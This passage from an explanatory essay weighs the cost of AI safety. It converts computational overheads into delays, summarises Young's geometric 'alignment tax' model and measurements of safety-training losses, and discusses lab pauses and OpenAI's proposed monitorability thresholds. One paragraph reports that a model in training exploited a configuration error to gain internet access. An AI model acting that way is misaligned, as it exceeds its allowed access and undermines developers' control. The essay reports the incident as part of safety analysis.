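Computation for a fixed level of capability gets cheaper quickly, so another way to express an overhead is as a delay. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If both designs get cheaper at that rate, the time that the safer design needs to match the ordinary design's present cost is

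$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln 13}$$

| Overhead | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.4 days |
| 1.1 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 99 days |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 100 | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years |

The safer design never catches up, even though a 2.7-year delay sounds more manageable than a thousandfold overhead. Suppose a task costs $1 with the ordinary design and $100 with the safer one. After 1.8 years, the safer design does the task for $1 and the ordinary one does it for a cent, so the safer design still costs 100 times as much. A rival who has kept spending $1 per task on the ordinary design now has capabilities that the safer design will not offer at that price for another 1.8 years.

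The gap narrows only if the safer design improves faster than the ordinary one. If the safer design's cost fell 20-fold a year while the ordinary design's fell 13-fold, a 100-fold overhead would take almost 11 years to disappear. If the safer design's cost fell only 10-fold a year, the overhead would pass 200-fold within three years. Sparse networks could plausibly improve more slowly than dense ones, because companies design their chips and software for dense networks.

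How much a delay matters depends on what the system is used for. Someone who wants a reliable translator loses little by waiting. In Kokotajlo's example of a race for a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, and an overhead of 2 is enough to cause that delay.

Epoch AI's rate describes the price of using models at capability levels that some model has already reached. It fits inference better than training, and it has little bearing on the frontier, where a developer that already uses all its chips cannot buy a hundred times as many.

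### Whether a tax has to exist

All of these arguments rely on the assumption that safety requires some sacrifice. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) gives a mathematical definition that allows this sacrifice to be zero. Each layer of a language model represents its input as a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability have their own directions in this space, and that moving the point along the safety direction makes the model behave more safely. Safety training shifts the point, and a penalty for departing from the original model limits the shift to a distance *B*.

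The tax rate is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v^{*} \rVert^2$$

Here *v*\* is the unit vector in the safety direction, and *P_C* projects it onto the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate τ ranges from 0, when the safety direction is perpendicular to every capability direction, to 1, when it lies entirely within their span. With a single capability, τ is the squared cosine of the angle α between the two directions.

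Young proves that the largest safety gain Δ_S for a given change in capability Δ_C is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

On the Pareto frontier, the safety gain with no change in capability is *B* sin α, or *B*√(1 − τ). If α is 120 degrees, τ is 0.25, and a developer can get 87 percent of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability. Getting the remaining 13 percent requires a capability loss of 0.5*B*.

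At an angle of 60 degrees τ is also 0.25, but going for the maximum safety gain now raises capability by 0.5*B*. Because the rate is a square, it is the same whether safety and capability conflict or improve together. Young says a rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but this is true only when the two directions are opposite. The rate is also 1 when they coincide, and each gain in safety then brings an equal gain in capability. The paper includes a result on such a "negative tax", but a developer can't tell from the tax rate alone whether to expect one.

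Young's second main result describes what happens as models grow. The rate splits into two parts, roughly

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

where *m'* is the number of capabilities that have nothing to do with safety. In a small space, unrelated directions overlap by accident because there isn't enough room to keep them apart. With 100 such capabilities, the accidental part is 0.1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in a space of 10,000. It stops shrinking if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the space.

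The other part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses much the same skills as manipulation. Knowledge of chemistry similarly overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. So scaling might remove the tax for some abilities but not others. Developers could check this by measuring the rate for each task across a family of models of different sizes.

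Nobody has yet run that test. The theory also assumes that directions describe safety and capability well, considers only small changes to a model, and covers average behaviour instead of deliberate attacks. It assumes the safety direction is already known, although choosing the right one may be the harder problem. It measures how much capability an existing model loses in further training, which is a narrower question than how much computation a proof gate or a readable network needs.

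### What safety training has cost

Measurements of safety training show small losses in most cases, and some show none. Young summarises several:

- In 2022 OpenAI's researchers reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks after training InstructGPT on human feedback.
- In 2024 Lin and colleagues found that averaging a model's weights from before and after such training gave the best balance between alignment and performance.
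- In 2025 Huang and colleagues found that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities.
- Also in 2025, Mou and colleagues limited safety training to a small set of directions in the weights and kept the loss within 1 percent.
- In 2026 Niu and colleagues removed the part of each safety update that would have affected capabilities. Safety improved, and most test scores fell by less than 1 percent, with larger losses in maths and coding.

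The older work that Canale cites even found gains in its larger models, which are now several generations old.

These results are evidence against the view that a safety tax is inevitable, at least when safety means training a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well in tests. Such training doesn't let a person read the model's reasoning or prove anything about it, and the designs that aim to make this possible have the large overheads.

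### Costs paid in time

By late 2026, the leading developers were accepting some delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to release. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows releases but gives it more confidence in them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary. The summary also reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

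Earlier in the year, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume under tighter security, and some needed changes first. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any security incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) gives both companies' accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

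At Epoch AI's rate, a delay of 11 days corresponds to a computational overhead of roughly 8 percent, and a delay of six weeks to roughly 34 percent. Both are much larger than Christiano's 1 percent and far smaller than the hundredfold overhead of a sparse network. Two companies accepted these delays once, under unusual circumstances, and they might accept longer ones.

Moving computation into safety research may delay a developer less than one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50 percent of its computation to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computation and that the lab's computation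 doubles every six months. On those assumptions, tripling the safety share to 15 percent by taking computation only from capability research extends the 18 months to about 19.3.

The lab can also take the computation from customers, which reduces its services but doesn't change when it reaches each level of capability. A limited cut in services, made mostly early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in Gan's more pessimistic scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in the milder one. The starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces the danger are assumptions. Gan represents rivals only by a deadline, so the model doesn't show whether they would use the delay to overtake the lab.

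In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI didn't know whether other labs applied comparable standards. They propose shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability. If every developer had to keep its models' reasoning readable, all of them would need the extra computation, and nobody would gain an advantage by skipping it.

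The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
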